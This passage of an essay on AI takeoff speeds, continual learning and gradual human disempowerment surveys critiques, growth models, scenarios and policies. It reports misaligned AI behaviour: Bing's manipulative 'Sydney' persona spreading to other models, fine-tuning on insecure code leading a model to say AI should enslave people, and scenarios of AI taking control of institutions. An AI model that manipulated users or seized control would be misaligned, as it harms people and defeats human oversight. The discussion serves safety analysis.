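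Another argument in the critique is that the people running the leading governments and AI companies probably wouldn't lose power unless AI was misaligned, meaning that it didn't do what they wanted. There are few of them, they could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. The critique's guess is that everyone losing influence despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. One reply is that a government's AI might serve the institution rather than its leader. Another is that leaders might accept a bargain that kept them rich and powerful for life and left AI in charge afterwards.

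The argument that gradual disempowerment would affect most people is much stronger than the argument that it would affect everyone. People who own little and hold no office could lose their influence even if AI did exactly what its owners asked. Explaining how the owners would also lose their influence takes more steps, and each is easier to doubt.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. People form opinions about what is happening to them and organise. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a political upheaval before the AI exists, which he calls a social singularity.

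He is right that people would resist, but resistance wouldn't necessarily restore their influence. A government facing unrest might automate its police sooner. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat most resistance, because companies and countries that hold back will lose ground to those that don't.

### Why a fast learner leaves little time

The critique's other main objection is that a slow loss gives people time to understand it and respond, with better AI to help them. A sharp takeoff would remove that time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives several reasons why using AI to improve AI might be extremely dangerous. AI's abilities would probably grow faster than safety research or public understanding. Each new model could be a bigger jump, so society would have no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A rival a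 few months behind would have much less capable AI, and a single misaligned system could corrupt all its successors.

How sharp the takeoff could be depends partly on the generation time, which is how long it takes for one AI system to help build the next. In a common model, if A is the AI's ability,

rate of improvement = k × Aʳ

where k is a constant. Growth is exponential when r is 1. When r is above 1, the model has ability reaching infinity at a definite date, although in reality something would stop it first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that ability can't do this if the generation time stays fixed, however large the improvements are. The generation time has to shrink rapidly towards zero.

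Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would then fit into 24 months. If training and testing always took at least a month, the first four would take 22.5 months and the rest would follow at one a month. That would rule out infinite growth, but it would still be too fast for a three-month safety review, because developers would build three more systems while reviewers were checking one.

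Continual learning could shorten the generation time. In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Nesov argues that AI may soon reason 100 to 1,000 times faster than people but still learn slowly. It would gain deep skills only when people or the AI itself trained the next model, and each round of training would take weeks to months. An AI that wrote deep skills into its weights as it worked wouldn't have to wait for the next model. This is the best reason for linking an unlock with a sharp takeoff, but it applies only if the AI can learn deep skills this way. An assistant that only remembered how a firm writes its invoices wouldn't speed up AI research much.

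### Four combinations

| Progress in learning | Loss of human influence | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Slow | Each release takes over a few more tasks. Companies and governments need people a little less every year, and no single step seems worth resisting. |
| Gradual | Fast | Learning improves steadily until AI can automate AI research. Progress then becomes too fast for laws and safety tests. |
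| Sudden | Slow | A breakthrough brings learning close to human level, but shortages of computing power, legal limits and cautious customers delay its use for years. |
| Sudden | Fast | One company finds the missing method, applies it to many copies and uses them to improve AI further before outsiders understand what has changed. |

People can lose influence quickly even if AI's ability to learn improves steadily and no new method is discovered. In the invented forecast used earlier, AI learned a tenth as well as a new employee, and this fraction doubled every 18 months. It would reach half of human level in about three and a half years. If AI could then do most AI research and made progress ten times faster, the next doubling, to human level, would take less than two months. Just over five months after that, AI would learn eight times as well as a person. People would have had several years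 of practice with weaker systems, but little time to apply what they had learned.

An unlock, however, could spread slowly if companies didn't have enough computing power to serve everyone who wanted it. Laws could also slow its spread. Even if an AI learned overnight how to judge legal cases, it couldn't issue verdicts until a legislature allowed it to.

These brakes would work much better in courts and hospitals than in AI research, which a company does on its own computers without asking customers or regulators to change anything. An unlock might therefore take years to reach most workplaces while causing very fast progress inside the company that found it. Safety depends heavily on whether the company uses the new method for its own research first.

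### Industrial growth without continual learning

A forum comment on AI risk argues that AI with no continual learning, not even through very long context windows, could probably still drive an industrial explosion. Robots would build more robots, factories and power plants. By 2050, data centres might draw more than 400 terawatts, over 1,300 times the 300 gigawatts that Amodei projected for 2029. The AI systems running this economy would be well placed to take control, perhaps mostly peacefully, as institutions handed them more of the work. People could still end up permanently powerless or extinct.

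Nesov's post gives dates for a similar scenario. AI automates the training of its successors between 2028 and 2032 and makes robots widely useful two or three years later. Industry then takes another three to five years to start producing robots on a huge scale. If the robot industry then doubled every year, it would be about 1,000 times as large after ten years, sometime between 2044 and 2050. That would give AI enough computing power to find whatever method was still missing. If each doubling took two years, the same growth would take 20 years.

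Nesov means this as an upper limit on how long a takeoff could take, not as his best guess. He gives a 50% chance of a takeoff by 2032. Some commenters thought even the limit was too long, because models have been improving quickly and investors would pay for robots before they were profitable. Others doubted that computing power would run short. He replied that the supply of machines for making advanced chips would limit it.

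This scenario conflicts with Patel's view that frozen models can't replace most workers, though the disagreement is partly about what counts as continual learning. In Nesov's version, AI keeps noticing what it can't do, builds training tasks and trains a new model every few weeks or months, which already counts as continual learning by the broad definition used here. If most jobs change slowly enough for this retraining to keep up, the industrial explosion doesn't need an unlock. If workers have to adapt from day to day, the explosion might stall before the robots arrive.

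The comment also suggests that frozen models might be easier to keep reasonably well aligned. Such models could then manage a later breakthrough more carefully than people would. It would be worse if human researchers found the missing method while AI was still too weak to help much with safety and enormous computing power was already available to scale the method up. So a late unlock isn't necessarily safer than an early one. People would have longer to prepare, but the takeoff could be sharper.

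### Whether job losses would raise the alarm

Nesov sees a possible benefit in early, shallow continual learning. Learning that only adapts a model to its workplace could make AI much more useful and put more people out of work without giving AI new deep skills. Voters and politicians would then take AGI more seriously before AI became much more dangerous. He thinks this could bring AGI significantly more attention in 2027 and 2028.

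One commenter doubted that the public would notice a particular advance. He knew a university professor who, in February 2024, offered students extra credit for correcting ChatGPT whenever it named someone else as the leading expert in his field. The professor believed they were teaching the model. People who think AI already learns from every conversation won't be surprised when it starts to. Nesov answered that he was thinking of visible job losses, not public understanding of the technique. That is more plausible, but other advances could also cause job losses, so continual learning may not be a special warning.

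Alarm might not lead to useful policy either. Another reply predicted that lobbying to protect jobs would attract far more money than lobbying to prevent catastrophes, and that AI companies could still weaken safety bills. Politicians could protect particular occupations without restricting the riskiest research.

The warning might also be brief. Nesov assumes that learning stays shallow for a while, but small improvements to a harmless version could eventually produce a dangerous one. On the sudden path, the ability to learn might appear without warning, although job losses from frozen models could still provide some warning.

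### When weights change after release

If weights change after release, safety tests go out of date, as in the Oxford Martin example of the coding assistant. If 1,000 firms each updated their own copy weekly, there would also be 52,000 versions a year to test, compared with 52 for one shared model updated weekly.

Pooling makes testing easier but mistakes more costly. Suppose each weekly update has a 0.5% chance of introducing a serious fault that testers miss and later updates don't remove. The chance of at least one such fault within a year is

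1 − 0.995⁵² ≈ 23%

If 1,000 firms each had a separate copy and faults were independent, about 230 firms would have a faulty copy by the end of the year. If they all used copies of a single pooled model, there would be a 77% chance that no firm was affected and a 23% chance that all of them were. The average number of affected firms is the same, but a fault in every copy could disrupt a whole industry at once. Firms also could not rely on one copy to check another's work, because both would have the same fault.

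Behaviour can also spread between companies through ordinary training data. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a volatile and manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and later models trained on those posts. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting were enough to get similar behaviour from Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. The harm was small, but nobody had tried to pass this personality on.

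Training can also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and didn't know about. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people, while the original model never did. A model trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class didn't change in this way.

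The researchers picked those eight questions, so 20% isn't an estimate of how often a model at work would go wrong. But the result suggests that an AI learning from an office where people routinely cut corners might also start to misbehave in other ways, which tests of the new skill alone would miss.

The forgetting experiments by Shenfeld, Wang and their colleagues mostly measured skills, and neither followed a model as it learned from real users. Cursor's Composer did learn from real users, and it picked up habits its developers hadn't intended.

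### Policies for one path or both

Some precautions make sense on either path. Providers could keep earlier versions of a model so they can undo a bad update, repeat safety tests before each update, and give pooled updates to a few customers first. Governments could also start measuring human influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and AI's role in courts and security forces. On the gradual path, governments could use these figures to spot a decline in human influence early enough to act. After an unlock, the figures would at least show which institutions had already handed over control.

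If people lose influence slowly, governments can respond with policies they adjust from year to year. They could raise taxes on AI revenue as wages fall, use the money to support people's incomes and their participation in important work, and require human approval for certain decisions. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because the more the limits cost, the harder companies will try to get around them. Countries that accept the limits could also fall behind those that don't. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that keeping people in charge could be a grave mistake if well-aligned AI would make better decisions.

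The same critique suggests leaving much of this work until the problem is clearer and AI can help with it. Waiting is reasonable for detailed rules for particular industries, but less so for laws on taxes and ownership. People have the most bargaining power while employers and governments still need them, so those laws may be harder to win later.

An unlock might leave no time to negotiate, so governments and companies would have to agree on their response beforehand. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions compulsory pauses when AI reaches set levels of ability, monthly limits on how much its abilities can grow, and bans on certain ways of using AI to improve AI. Such rules would also help if gradual learning led to very fast automated research.

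Limits on how fast AI's abilities can grow would do little about a slow loss of human influence. A limit of 10% a month would still allow those abilities to triple in a year and grow about 300-fold in five years. But a rule that requires a pause after a breakthrough would cost very little if the breakthrough never came, whereas companies would have to pay for human oversight every year.
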